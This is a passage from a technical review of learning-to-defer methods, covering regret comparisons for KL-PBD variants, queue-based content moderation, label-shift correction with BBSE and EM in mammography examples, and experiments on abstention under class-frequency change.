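The score was informative on the mathematics problems but nearly useless on MedMCQA, where accuracy barely varied with the score below 100% agreement. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger Qwen3 model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

The table compares KL-PBD with three alternatives that use the same queue calculation. One uses plain averages. Another treats the raw score as the accuracy, so 80% agreement counts as 80% accuracy. It never revises this and updates only its estimate of how often each score occurs, so it is close to a frozen rule.

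The third, KL-PBD+, is a less cautious version of KL-PBD. It replaces log T + log log T with the logarithm of the ratio of cases seen at a level to cases reviewed there. While reviewers check nearly every case, this logarithm is close to zero and the bound stays near the average. As unreviewed cases accumulate, the bound falls until the system requests another review. In the example without a queue, ten correct reviews in a row would let the model answer until the level's 178th case. The regret theorems don't cover this version because they require a fixed right-hand side.

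| Final regret, mean of 100 runs | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Plain average | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 314 | 116 | 1,931 | 1,109 |
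| Qwen2.5-0.5B, NuminaMath | 299 | 115 | 1,141 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MedMCQA | 101 | 47 | 2,520 | 1,366 |

On MedMCQA, trusting the raw score led to 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+ and 14 to 26 times that of KL-PBD. On the mathematics problems, it beat KL-PBD in three of the six combinations. In one of these, where the score was nearly calibrated, it also beat KL-PBD+.

Measured against the raw-score rule as the frozen baseline, KL-PBD recovered 93% to 96% of the loss on MedMCQA. In the three combinations where the raw score did better, KL-PBD's share was −83%, −97% and −192%. KL-PBD+ recovered between 36% and 98% in eight combinations and −13% in the ninth. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of updating, because developers would normally fit the frozen rule to past cases instead of using the raw score.

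Whether updating the score reduces regret also depends on the length of the run. With the larger Qwen3 model on NuminaMath, the raw score had a regret of 22 after 10,000 cases, compared with 49 for KL-PBD+. After 200,000 cases, the raw score's regret had risen to 465, compared with 120 for KL-PBD+. A fixed error in the score adds the same amount of regret on every case, while the regret from learning comes mostly at the start. An operator with a roughly calibrated score and only a few thousand cases may therefore have little reason to update it.

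KL-PBD's remaining regret came mainly from deferring too often. Halfway through a run on MedMCQA with the smaller Qwen3 model, when two cases were waiting, it still deferred answers scoring up to 30%, while the optimal policy deferred only those scoring 5% or less. Plain averages did badly everywhere.

All these regrets compare an algorithm with the best policy that uses only the 21 levels. KL-PBD can learn that a higher score goes with a lower accuracy and reorder the levels, but it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one within a level. Its low regret on MedMCQA means that it quickly learned that the score was of little use. A better confidence signal might have helped far more.

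### Fallible reviewers and changing accuracy

KL-PBD treats the reviewer's answer as the truth, so any disagreement counts as an error by the model. In the example without a queue, it defers when the model and the radiologist disagree on more than 25% of cases. The ideal rule subtracts the cases where only the model is right from those where only the radiologist is right.

Suppose the model is right on 80% of images and the radiologist on 90%, with independent errors and two possible labels. Only the radiologist is right on 18% of images, and only the model on 8%. This 10-point difference doesn't justify a fee of 0.25, so the model should answer. But the two disagree on 26% of images, and KL-PBD would keep deferring all the images indefinitely, with an average loss of 0.35 per case instead of 0.20. More reviews can't correct this, because they all contain the same bias.

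The assumption that accuracies never change is more serious for a system in long use. Suppose the model is right on 95% of cases until new machines arrive at case 50,000, and on 60% afterwards. KL-PBD avoids the trap at the start of a run but falls into it here, because it stops reviewing after about 97 labels and, without a queue to move the threshold, never starts again. After the change, it loses 0.15 on each of the remaining 50,000 cases, or 7,500 in total.

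KL-PBD+ would eventually detect the change, because its bound falls as unreviewed cases accumulate. But its reviews become rarer over time. In this example it would trigger reviews around cases 48,000, 57,000 and 67,000. Each review after the change has only a 40% chance of revealing an error, though one error would be enough to make it resume regular deferrals.

To detect a change within a set time, a system has to keep reviewing some cases that the model seems able to answer. It also has to discount old labels, or a long good record will outweigh recent errors. The simplest way to do both is to restart KL-PBD at regular intervals. With a restart every 1,000 cases, KL-PBD needs about 61 reviews per interval to establish that a 95% accurate model may answer, which adds a loss of about 12. These losses total about 610 by the time the change occurs at case 50,000. The change then adds at most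 about 150 before the next restart, so the total is about 760, compared with 7,500 without restarts. If no change occurs, the extra loss over the whole run is about 1,200 with restarts and 19 with a single start.

Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of cases, and the logarithmic bound no longer applies. Any method that reviews a constant share of cases has this problem. Saketos and colleagues added forced reviews to one of their baselines, with a probability that fell over the run as 2/√t at case t. By case 100,000, this forces a review of about one in 160 of the cases that would otherwise go unreviewed, which keeps the total number of forced reviews down but slows the response to late changes.

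### Reviews that also train the model

In KL-PBD the model's answers stay fixed, and the labels only determine who answers. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), the labels also change what the model answers. The paper studies moderation on a social platform, where reviewers are scarce. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

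For each new post, the system decides whether to keep it up or take it down for now, and whether to send it for review. It also chooses which waiting post reviewers see next. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer reverses it or the post's lifetime ends, so a late review is worth less than an early one.

The model distinguishes posts only by type, such as text or video, and even perfect knowledge of a type leaves errors on individual posts. If half of all text posts do harm of 1 per period and the other half do as much good, the expected loss is 0.5 per period whether the system keeps them or removes them. Only a review can do better. Lykouris and Weng's basic algorithm, BACID, sends a post for review if

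β × expected loss per period without review × lifetime ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting

The left side is the loss that a review could prevent, and the right side represents the delay that one more post would cause. The weight β is 1/√(number of types × longest lifetime). With a single type, a loss of 0.5 and a lifetime of 10,000 periods, β is 0.01, and the system admits new posts until about 50 are waiting. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

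If the system sends no posts for review, or sends all of them, its average loss above the benchmark can grow in proportion to the lifetime of a post. Sending everything fails when, for example, reviewers can handle only half the posts, because the queue grows until posts expire before anyone reads them. Under BACID, the average loss above the benchmark grows only with the square root of the lifetime, and no deterministic policy with fixed rules can improve on that rate.

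The guarantee holds even when the mix of posts and the number of reviewers change over time in ways the system doesn't know in advance. BACID doesn't need to forecast these changes because it uses the queue, which lengthens when there is too much work. In a simulation, Lykouris and Weng alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two reviewers for 1,000. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while a rule that knew the arrival rates and staffing of every period but ignored the actual queue did much worse.

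### Why optimism alone fails here

BACID assumes that the system knows how harmful each type is on average. Lykouris and Weng show that if it doesn't, the approach that worked for KL-PBD can fail completely. That approach assumes the highest loss that the data allow, and so favours review.

In their simulation, text posts are as above, with a lifetime of 10,000 periods. Videos have a lifetime of 1,000 periods, and 95% are harmful. Only text arrives in the first 5,000 periods, and after that 40% of new posts are videos. The system has no reviewed videos, so it estimates their average harm at zero and keeps them all up. Even on the most optimistic assumption, reviewing a video could prevent a loss of only 1,000, compared with 5,000 for a text post. The admission rule therefore lets at least 35 text posts wait for review, but at most eight videos. Both types take equally long to review, so reviewers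 always take from the longer queue, which is the text queue. Reviewers saw none of the about 38,000 videos that arrived during the run.

That priority is correct for the current posts. A system with complete information about videos would also never send one for review. It would take them all down, at an expected loss of 0.05 per period, whereas the optimistic system leaves them up at a loss of 0.95. The optimistic system values a review by how much it can reduce the loss on the post under review, and leaves out how much the label would reduce the loss on later posts. KL-PBD can leave out the effect on later posts because its labels never change the model's answers.

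Lykouris and Weng's remedy, OLBACID, adds a label-driven queue that holds one post at a time. A new post enters if the queue is empty and it is still unclear from the data whether posts of that type are harmful or harmless on average. Reviewers take this post before any other. Limiting the queue to one post keeps label collection from using up the reviewers' time. By the paper's confidence formula, roughly 100 reviewed videos would be enough to establish that videos are harmful on average. Under OLBACID, the average excess loss per period from learning shrinks towards zero over long runs.

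The rule for entering this queue is somewhat crude. Text posts in the example have an average harm of exactly zero, so their status never becomes clear and they keep competing with videos for the reserved place. Reviewing them still corrects individual posts, but it can't improve the model's decisions about text. Estimating each type separately would take too long with very many types, so another version of the algorithm shares information between types with similar features and counts queues by groups with similar review times.

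OLBACID can adapt to a changing workload, but it would be slow to detect a change in how harmful a type of content is. Once the data establish that videos are harmful, videos lose access to the reserved place. If most videos later became harmless, the system would keep removing them for a long time, unless the ordinary queue happened to supply new labels.

### Guarantees without fixed accuracies

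Online selective classification has the same feedback but no queue. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) does not assume fixed accuracies. An adversary may choose each case in response to the system's earlier decisions, and the system receives a label only when it abstains. The system is compared with the classifier that abstains least often among those in a given family that make no mistakes during the whole run.

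For any μ above 0 and up to 1, their algorithms make at most T^μ mistakes and abstain about T^(1−μ) more times than the reference, up to logarithmic factors. For T = 1,000,000 cases, μ = 1/2 allows about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra abstentions, while μ = 1/3 allows about 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra abstentions. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off as T grows. Saketos and colleagues cite *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) as more recent work on the trade-off between errors and labels.

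These guarantees still hold under drift, but the reference becomes weaker. If the right answer for some kind of case changes halfway through the run, a fixed classifier that always gives the same answer to such cases will make mistakes. The error-free reference therefore has to abstain on them both before and after the change. A system could match this reference and still send experts many cases that an updated model could have answered.

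## Theory: correcting for changed class frequencies without labels

Outcomes in screening can take years to arrive, but a system can correct for label shift without them. It estimates the new class priors from the scores of incoming cases, then recalculates both sides of the deferral rule. This works only if the images within each class look the same as before.

Suppose the share of women with cancer rises from 10% to 30%. These figures are more realistic for a clinic for women with symptoms than for a screening programme, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

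### Correcting the model's probabilities

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' theorem. The distribution of images within a class is

p(x | y) = P(y | x) × p(x) / P(y)

This holds before and after the change, and under label shift the left side is the same both times. Equating the two right sides gives

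new P(y | x) = old P(y | x) × w(y) × old p(x) / new p(x), with w(y) = new P(y) / old P(y)

The factor old p(x) / new p(x) is the same for every class, so the system doesn't need its value. The system multiplies each old probability by w(y) and divides the results by their sum.

In the example, w is 0.30/0.10 = 3 for cancer and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for healthy. If the frozen model gives a mammogram a 30% probability of cancer, the weighted scores are 0.30 × 3 = 0.90 for cancer and 0.70 × 0.78 = 0.54 for healthy. Dividing the cancer score by the sum of the two gives a corrected probability of 0.90/1.44, or about 0.62, so the model's answer changes from "healthy" to "cancer".

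### Resetting the expert's side too

A system that merely abstains can stop there, provided it makes its decisions from the corrected probabilities. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, use the correction in this way, and point out that thresholds tuned on old validation data do not adapt. A deferral rule also contains the expert's chance of being right, which depends on the class probabilities as well:

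P(expert correct | x) = P(cancer | x) × sensitivity + P(healthy | x) × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the radiologist catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women the radiologist clears. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.9 for every kind of image, and a consultation costs 0.10. For the mammogram above, the three possible calculations are:

| | Expert correct | Model correct | Gain from deferring | Decision |
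|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 | Defer |
| After, both sides reset | 0.713 | 0.623 | 0.09 | Model answers |
| After, only the model's side reset | 0.81 | 0.623 | 0.187 | Defer (wrong) |

The radiologist is more accurate on healthy women than on women with cancer, so the radiologist's expected accuracy on an image falls when that image becomes more likely to show cancer. If the system corrects only the model's predictions for the new class frequencies, it still uses the old estimate of the radiologist's accuracy.

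The mistake costs only 0.01 on this image, but the frozen rule also misroutes many others. With these error rates, the gain from deferring exceeds 0.10 whenever the current probability of cancer is between 28.6% and 61.5%. The change in priors doesn't move this band. What changes is which frozen scores fall inside it:

| Rule after the change | Frozen scores it defers |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.6% to 61.5% |
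| Only the model's side reset | 6.8% to 36.6% |
| Both sides reset | 9.4% to 29.3% |

The frozen rule defers almost none of the images it should. Resetting only the model's side is much better, but it still sends the radiologist too many images at both ends.

A full reset requires the expert's accuracy on each class, which a frozen rule usually lacks. A radiologist with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right on 81% of images like the one above, and so is a radiologist with 81% sensitivity and 81% specificity. The change in class frequencies lowers the first radiologist's accuracy to 71% but leaves the second's at 81%, so resetting only the model's side would be correct for the second. Mozannar and Sontag's network learns only the expert's overall accuracy, and Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule learns only the difference between expert and model. To reset either, developers must also estimate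 the expert's accuracy separately for each class.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) builds this dependence into the rule. It reweights the class probabilities by the expert's loss on each label, so the system defers when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. Mou and colleagues likewise define the expert's accuracy through the joint distribution of the true label and the expert's answer for a given input. The two-sided reset therefore needs a slightly stronger assumption than ordinary label shift. Within each class, the joint distribution of the images and the expert's answers to them must stay the same.

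### Estimating the new priors from a confusion matrix

The system still has to estimate the new prior of 30%. The share of images the model flags is not a direct estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cancers. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know what share actually have pneumonia.

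Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), uses the classifier's known error rates:

1. On old labelled cases, developers measure how often the frozen classifier flags each class. Suppose it flags 80% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women.
2. On new unlabelled cases, the system counts the flags. Suppose it flags 31%.
3. It solves 0.31 = 0.8 × prior + 0.1 × (1 − prior), which gives a prior of (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30.

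With more classes, step 3 becomes a system of linear equations. The confusion matrix records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, and multiplying its inverse by the new answer frequencies gives the new priors.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth under three assumptions. Label shift must hold, every class that occurs in the new data must also have occurred in the old data, and the confusion matrix must have an inverse. The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, but it has to stay fixed. If operators change the cut-off for flagging, the 80% and 10% figures no longer apply. The system should therefore keep using the frozen classifier to estimate priors, even after correcting the probabilities it uses for routing.

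### Estimating them by expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues use the model's probabilities instead of its flags. If the new priors were known, the system could correct every probability, and if the corrected probabilities were known, their average would give the new priors. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two:

1. It starts with the old priors.
2. It corrects the model's probabilities for every new case, using the current estimate of the priors.
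3. It averages the corrected probabilities over all new cases and takes the result as the next estimate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

Suppose the model gives only two scores, 47% for images it flags and 2.4% for the rest. With the error rates above, these are the correct probabilities when 10% of women have cancer. If the model flags 31% of the new images, the first estimate, which is the average score, is 16%. This is too low because the scores are based on the old prior of 10%. The next estimates are 22%, 25%, 28% and 29%, and the process converges to 30%.

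Each round increases the likelihood of the new data, which is the probability of the observed scores under the estimated priors. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, note that the logarithm of this likelihood is concave in the class ratios, so a search cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

EM and BBSE agree in this example because only two scores are possible, and these carry no more information than a flag. With finer scores, BBSE still treats an image just below the cut-off like one that is almost certainly healthy, while EM uses the difference between their scores. Garg and colleagues show that BBSE is roughly equivalent to EM with the scores coarsened in this way. In their experiments, EM with calibrated scores had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE, depending on the size of the shift.

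Saerens and colleagues also compared EM with a confusion-matrix method on artificial data with two classes that were equally common in training. When the true share of one class fell to 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Part of the gap is probably due to measuring the confusion matrix on the training cases, where networks usually make fewer errors than on new ones. Both estimates still brought classification accuracy close to what the true priors would have given.

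*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method that updates the priors one case at a time. The method starts from the predicted classes of the most confident cases. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each prediction and adding the most likely class to the count. It consistently beat EM on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and needs a weaker form of calibration than EM does. However, it assumes that the classifier is confident and right on most cases of every class, and this assumption may fail for a rare disease. In the two-score example, no image starts with a cancer probability above 50%, so the method would count every woman as healthy and estimate the prior probability of cancer at zero.

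### When the scores determine the priors

Garg and colleagues prove that the priors are identifiable if the classes' score distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. With two classes, cancers and healthy breasts only need to have different score distributions.

With three classes, it can be harder to notice that the condition fails. Suppose half of all benign lesions get scores like those of cancers and the other half get scores like those of healthy breasts. If an extra 10% of women have benign lesions, the distribution of scores is the same as if an extra 5% had cancer and an extra 5% were healthy. No method that uses only the scores can distinguish these two changes, however many cases arrive. For a calibrated model, the condition holds exactly when the confusion matrix of its probabilities is invertible, which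 developers can check before deployment.

### How precise the estimate is

Even when the priors are identifiable, estimates from a limited number of cases are noisy. With 500 new cases, the share of flagged images has a standard error of √(0.31 × 0.69/500), or about 0.021. BBSE divides by 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which raises the standard error of the estimated prior to about 0.03.

In the deferral example, the decision changes at a prior of 0.293. An estimate centred on 0.30 with this standard error falls below that threshold about 41% of the time. The system then consults the radiologist unnecessarily, which adds 0.01 to the loss. With an estimate of 0.27, one standard error too low, the system also misroutes images near both ends of the deferral band, but none of these mistakes adds more than 0.045.

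A weak classifier makes the estimate much noisier. If it flags 35% of cancers and 25% of healthy women, BBSE divides by 0.1, and the standard error from 500 cases is 0.20. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the class ratios has the same dependence. It is of order

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

for n old labelled cases, m new unlabelled ones and k classes, where w is the vector of class ratios and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes at all, σ is zero. Errors in the matrix matter as well as errors in the new counts. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which applies BBSE to a stream of cases, notes that inverting the matrix can amplify slight errors in it.

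The prior is harder to estimate in real screening than in the example because cancer is so rare. At the 1.7% cancer rate that Kelly and colleagues found, a sample of 500 women would give a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is larger than the prior. Reducing the error to 0.3 points would take about 22,500 women. If the classifier's false-positive rate were 11% instead of the assumed 10%, the estimate would rise from 1.7% to about 3.1% even if the cancer rate had not changed.

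### Why EM needs calibration

BBSE measures the classifier's error rates, whereas EM assumes its stated probabilities are correct. Suppose the model gives flagged images a score of 80% when only 47% of them had cancer in the old data. With 31% of new images flagged, EM estimates a cancer rate of 38% instead of 30%. If the cancer rate hasn't changed and the model still flags 17% of images, EM estimates 19% instead of 10%, so the system would correct for a shift that didn't happen.

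Garg and colleagues prove that EM converges to the true priors if the model is canonically calibrated and the priors are identifiable. Canonical calibration means that, among all cases with the same set of output probabilities, each class's frequency equals its predicted probability. They also show that calibrating each class separately is not enough when there are several classes. Neural networks are rarely canonically calibrated without adjustment. In earlier experiments that Garg and colleagues cite, EM did worse than BBSE on raw network outputs but better after recalibration.

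Another remedy is for EM to use the average of the model's own probabilities on old validation data in place of the true old priors. Zhang and colleagues report that this works better. In the example, this average is 16%. If nothing has changed, the first round of EM returns 16% again, so the ratios stay at 1 and the probabilities don't change. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) similarly uses an "implicit prior", the old prior that would be consistent with the model's outputs. In a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, EM did at least as well with this prior as with the true one. The estimates got worse as calibration got worse, especially when the model was underconfident, but they stayed far closer to the new priors than they would have been with no correction.

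### Do experts keep the same error rates?

The two-sided reset assumes that the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when cancer becomes more common. Research on human readers contradicts this.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. With these included, about 1% of the images the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so prevalence may not be the only cause. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report results in the same direction.

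Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and airport baggage. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from other images did not change reliably. The effect did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. It was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, which seldom happens in clinics, and small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect in a clinic may be smaller. The compared prevalences also differed by at least 25 percentage points, more than the 20 in the example, and the effect tended to be larger when the difference was larger.

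A modest change of this kind can reverse the decision in the example. In the standard signal detection model, if a radiologist's sensitivity rises from 60% to 70% with no improvement in skill, specificity falls from 90% to about 84%. The radiologist's accuracy on the mammogram with a corrected cancer probability of 62.3% is then 75%, and the gain from deferring is 0.13 instead of 0.09. The system should now defer, so a reset that holds the expert's error rates fixed makes the wrong decision.

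Correct routing partly counteracts the problem. A radiologist who reads only deferred cases responds to the share of cancers among those cases, not among all women who attend. When the system resets both sides, every image it defers still has a cancer probability between 28.6% and 61.5%, as before the change. Under the frozen rule, the range would be 61% to 86%, so the radiologist's list would change much more. Developers should therefore measure the radiologist's error rates on a deferred list, not on ordinary screening. Adjustment may also take time. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about images of skin lesions, notes that what people have already seen influences what they report next.

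Resetting the model may also affect how radiologists who see its output read scans. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers of the cancer-rich set saw the output of an AI system calibrated for ordinary screening. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. A new cut-off for the model's flags could therefore change the radiologist error rates that the reset assumes.

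The classifier's error rates can also change if the kinds of cancer change along with the number of cases. In a clinic for women with symptoms, tumours may be larger and easier to see than in screening. The images within each class would then differ, so the label shift assumption would fail even though the class frequencies had changed. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that tests developed where a disease is common typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer.

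### A new scanner that looks like more cancer

Suppose the share of women with cancer stays at 10%, but a new scanner doubles the classifier's false-positive rate from 10% to 20%. The classifier now flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26% of women. BBSE still uses the old error rates, so it estimates the prior at (0.26 − 0.10)/0.7, or 23%. EM gives the same estimate from the two-score model.

The correction then pushes the probabilities in the wrong direction:

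| | More cancer | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| True share of women with cancer | 30% | 10% |
| Women flagged | 31% | 26% |
| Estimated share with cancer | 30% | 23% |
| Flagged women who have cancer | 77% | 31% |
| Model's probability for them, frozen | 47% | 47% |
| Model's probability for them, corrected | 77% | 70% |
| Best decision for flagged images | Model answers "cancer" | Defer |

After the scanner change, the frozen rule is still right to send flagged images to the radiologist. If the radiologist's error rates are the same on the new images, the 260 flagged images among 1,000 women lead to 50 errors, and consultation fees add the equivalent of 26 more, for a total loss of 76. The corrected system acts on its 70% estimate and answers "cancer" for all 260 women. Since 180 of them are healthy, the correction raises the loss on flagged images from 76 to 180.

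The flag rate alone can't reveal the mistake, because any rate between 10% and 80% is consistent with some prior. The full distribution of scores can reveal it if no mixture of the old cancer scores and the old healthy scores reproduces that distribution. Label-shift alarms that use only the model's outputs have the same limitation. In Lipton and colleagues' test, a change in the outputs proves a change in priors only if label shift is the sole possible cause.

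Operators can also check whether an estimate is plausible. Kelly and colleagues' model flagged a higher share of women on a newer type of machine than on an older one, by 4.6 percentage points. If label shift explained the whole difference, the cancer rates of the two groups would have to differ by at least 4.6 points, because each extra point of prevalence raises the share flagged by at most one point. Only 1.7% of the women had cancer, so a difference that large is implausible.

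A few labels would settle the question in the example. Of 20 flagged women, about 15 would have cancer if the disease had become more common, and about six if the scanner were the cause. As long as the system keeps deferring flagged images, follow-up of those women will supply these labels. It would be sensible to wait for them before letting the model handle such cases.

### Estimating from every arriving case

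Both estimators need the scores of all arriving cases, both kept and deferred. In the two-score example, the system defers every flagged image before the change and keeps the others. Applying BBSE only to the kept cases gives a flag rate of 0% and an estimated prior of (0 − 0.10)/0.7, or −14%. Applying it only to the deferred cases gives a flag rate of 100% and an estimate of 129%. EM's estimates always stay between 0% and 100%, so it would give 0% for the kept cases and 100% for the deferred ones.

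Routing selects cases by their scores, which breaks the label-shift assumption within each group. The cancers among the kept cases are the ones the classifier failed to flag, so they do not look like cancers in general. Saerens and colleagues assume that selection may depend on the class but not on the input. Importance weighting is the usual solution when selection does depend on the input, but it fails for a fixed deferral rule because some cases have no chance of entering the group.

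Using every case takes little extra work, since the estimators need no labels. The model only has to score each image before the routing decision, and the system has to store the score even if a radiologist takes the case. If some images go straight to a radiologist without a score, for instance because a woman reported a lump, the remaining cases are again a selected group, and the estimate of cancer frequency will probably be too low.

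## Controlled experiments: class-frequency correction in systems that abstain

Shrikumar and colleagues' 2018 paper is an early test of class-frequency correction in a system that can abstain. The system sets difficult cases aside, nobody answers them, and only the remaining cases count toward the results. The later experiments discussed below require the model to answer every case and measure classification accuracy or the error in the estimated priors. None of these experiments includes an expert, so they give only indirect evidence about deferral.

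### Abstaining on film reviews and pet photographs

Shrikumar and colleagues trained one network to recognise positive film reviews and another to tell dogs from cats. In each task, the two classes were equally common in the validation data, but the test data had twice as many negatives (negative reviews, or cats) as positives. They created this shift by resampling within classes, so the label-shift assumption held by design. They calibrated the models on validation data, used EM to correct the probabilities, and let the system abstain on 15% or 30% of cases.

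They measured sensitivity at 99% specificity, counting only the cases the model answered. When the model answered every case, sensitivity was 35.7% for the reviews and 33.2% for the pets. The correction did not change these figures, because with two classes it preserves the order of cases by probability. Any difference in the table therefore comes from which cases the model abstained on. Each cell gives the sensitivity without and then with the correction, averaged over 30 runs.

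| How the system picks cases to set aside | Reviews, 15% | Reviews, 30% | Pets, 15% | Pets, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated gain in sensitivity | 49.6 → 52.4 | 62.3 → 70.7 | 44.4 → 46.0 | 56.2 → 61.4 |
| Lowest confidence | 39.1 → 43.2 | 44.3 → 55.5 | 36.7 → 41.2 | 41.3 → 52.3 |
| Class-specific thresholds | 44.1 → 49.3 | 69.8 → 58.7 | 40.2 → 44.5 | 61.5 → 52.9 |

The method in the first row is the paper's own. It simulates labels for the test cases from the calibrated probabilities, calculates the sensitivity if the system abstained on each band of scores, and picks the best band. Correct priors make the simulated labels more realistic, so the method finds a better band.

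The class-specific thresholds come from a method that Fumera, Roli and Giacinto published in 2000. The system abstains if it would answer "positive" with a probability below one threshold, or "negative" with a probability below another. A search on the old validation data finds the pair of thresholds with the best result. With these thresholds, the correction lowered sensitivity by about 11 points on the reviews and 9 on the pets at 30% abstention, but raised it by 4 to 5 points at 15%.

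Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the losses to the old thresholds. For this measure, we can trace them more specifically to applying those thresholds to corrected scores. Sensitivity and specificity depend only on the scores within each class, so under label shift, abstaining on a given band of frozen scores gives the same sensitivity whatever the class mix. The old band was therefore still good, although the number of cases in it changed. The correction halved every case's odds of being positive while the thresholds stayed the same, so the system began to abstain on a different band, centred near a frozen score of 67% instead of 50%.

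At 15% abstention, moving the band up probably helped by accident, because sensitivity at 99% specificity depends on high-scoring cases, which a narrow band around 50% hardly reaches. This may also explain part of the gain in the lowest-confidence row. If positives had become more common instead, the correction would have moved the band down, away from the high-scoring cases, and sensitivity might have fallen. The experiments tested the two datasets only with a shift towards negatives.

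### Grading eye disease

The third test used photographs of the retina, graded from 0 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 4 (the most severe form). The team made the higher grades more common by adding flipped and rotated copies of their images, up to eight per image. They measured weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true grades and about 0 for chance agreement. In this measure, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one.

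With several classes, the correction can also change the model's answers. It raised kappa from 0.732 to 0.782 before abstention. At 30% abstention, it raised kappa from 0.823 to 0.856 with the paper's own method and from 0.779 to 0.834 with the lowest-confidence rule. These gains are about as large as the gain without abstention, so they may come mostly from better answers rather than a better choice of cases to set aside. Another rule, which abstains on cases whose probabilities are closest to the class priors, did slightly worse with the correction at 30% abstention (0.840 against 0.846) but better at 10%.

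None of the three tests included a version that knew the true new priors, so the share of loss recovered can't be calculated.

### Better estimates, but hardly better answers

In 2020 the same three researchers published a study of the estimation step. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that EM works best after a calibration that also adjusts each class by its own constant. Their own method, LEIP, is the incremental one described in the previous section. It uses the validation data to set the cut-off for which cases count as confident. If the model recognises 85% of the cases in its worst class, LEIP starts with the most confident 85% of the new cases. After working through the rest, it corrects all the cases again with the resulting priors and counts the predicted classes.

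Zhang and colleagues compared LEIP with EM on CIFAR-10, drawing 50 random class mixes at each of three levels of shift. The table shows the mean squared error (in thousandths) of the estimated class ratios with 2,500 validation images.

| Calibration | Method | Extreme shift | Moderate shift | Mild shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | EM | 14.06 | 3.37 | 1.45 |
| None | LEIP | 12.62 | 2.83 | 1.08 |
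| Temperature and class constants | EM | 3.16 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Temperature and class constants | LEIP | 2.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Calibration mattered more than the choice of method under extreme shift. LEIP's lead is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On MNIST's handwritten digits, EM did better than LEIP in 15 of 18 comparisons with no calibration or only temperature scaling. LEIP did better in all of these comparisons when the team calculated the ratios from counted validation labels instead of the model's average probabilities. Counting also reduced EM's error on uncalibrated models, which contradicts the earlier advice to use the average probabilities.

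The better estimates made little difference to the answers. Under extreme shift, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly, whether the priors came from LEIP, EM or a confusion-matrix method. Under milder shifts, the change in accuracy was not significant. Average recall, which gives every class equal weight, fell markedly under extreme shift. A correction aimed at accuracy should have this effect, because when a class becomes rare, the model needs stronger evidence to predict it and so misses more of its cases. For a rare disease, this drop in recall is a reason to use the version of the deferral rule that penalizes missed cases more heavily.

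### Priors that keep moving

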